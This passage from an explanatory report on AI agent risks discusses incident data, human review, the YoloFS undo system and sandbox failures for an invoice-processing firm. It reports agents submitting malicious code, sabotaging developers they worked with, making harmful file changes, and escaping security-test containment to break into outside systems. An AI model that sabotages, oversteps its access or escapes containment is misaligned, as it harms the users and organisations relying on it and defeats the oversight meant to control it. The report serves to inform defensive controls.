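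These figures can't be converted into failure rates because nobody reports how many times agents handled files without trouble. The collection includes 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about GitHub's Copilot, but this does not show that Claude Code is more dangerous. It may have had more users working with files, or users who were more likely to complain in public.

The same gap makes it impossible to judge from the 105 cases how well human review works. When a user reads a request and refuses it because it would delete the wrong folder, there is usually nothing to report, so the collection contains many of review's failures and almost none of its successes. It also leaves out damage that nobody noticed. The invoice firm could get better figures for its own agents by recording every payment, every refusal and the reason for it, and comparing the errors it stopped with those it found later.

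### Checks that limited the damage

Review sometimes stops an agent. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported on runs during which an open-source maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code. Maintainers decide which contributions a software project accepts, so this one acted as the checker in a maker and checker arrangement, with the knowledge to judge the code and the power to refuse it. One rejection does not show how often maintainers catch such code, and most of the developers in *Coding With "Enemy"* missed sabotage by an agent they were working with.

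Being able to undo an action also helps when review fails, as the rollback did at SaaStr. The researchers who analyzed the 290 reports also built YoloFS, which sets an agent's file changes aside until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the harm. In the other three, they mistook the harmful changes for part of the job, but the user could still reject them before they became permanent. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had to respond to fewer requests.

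Like Caper, YoloFS can't reverse a payment. It also has to prompt for approval before an agent reads a secret, because nobody can undo the reading.

Isolation can fail too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in security tests had broken into other organisations' systems, although the tests were supposed to contain them. Even specialist laboratories can therefore misjudge their own containment. These agents were attempting hacking tasks, so the incidents do not show how often an invoice agent would escape. The invoice firm should still assume that its sandbox may fail, and make sure that an agent that escapes has no credential that can release money.
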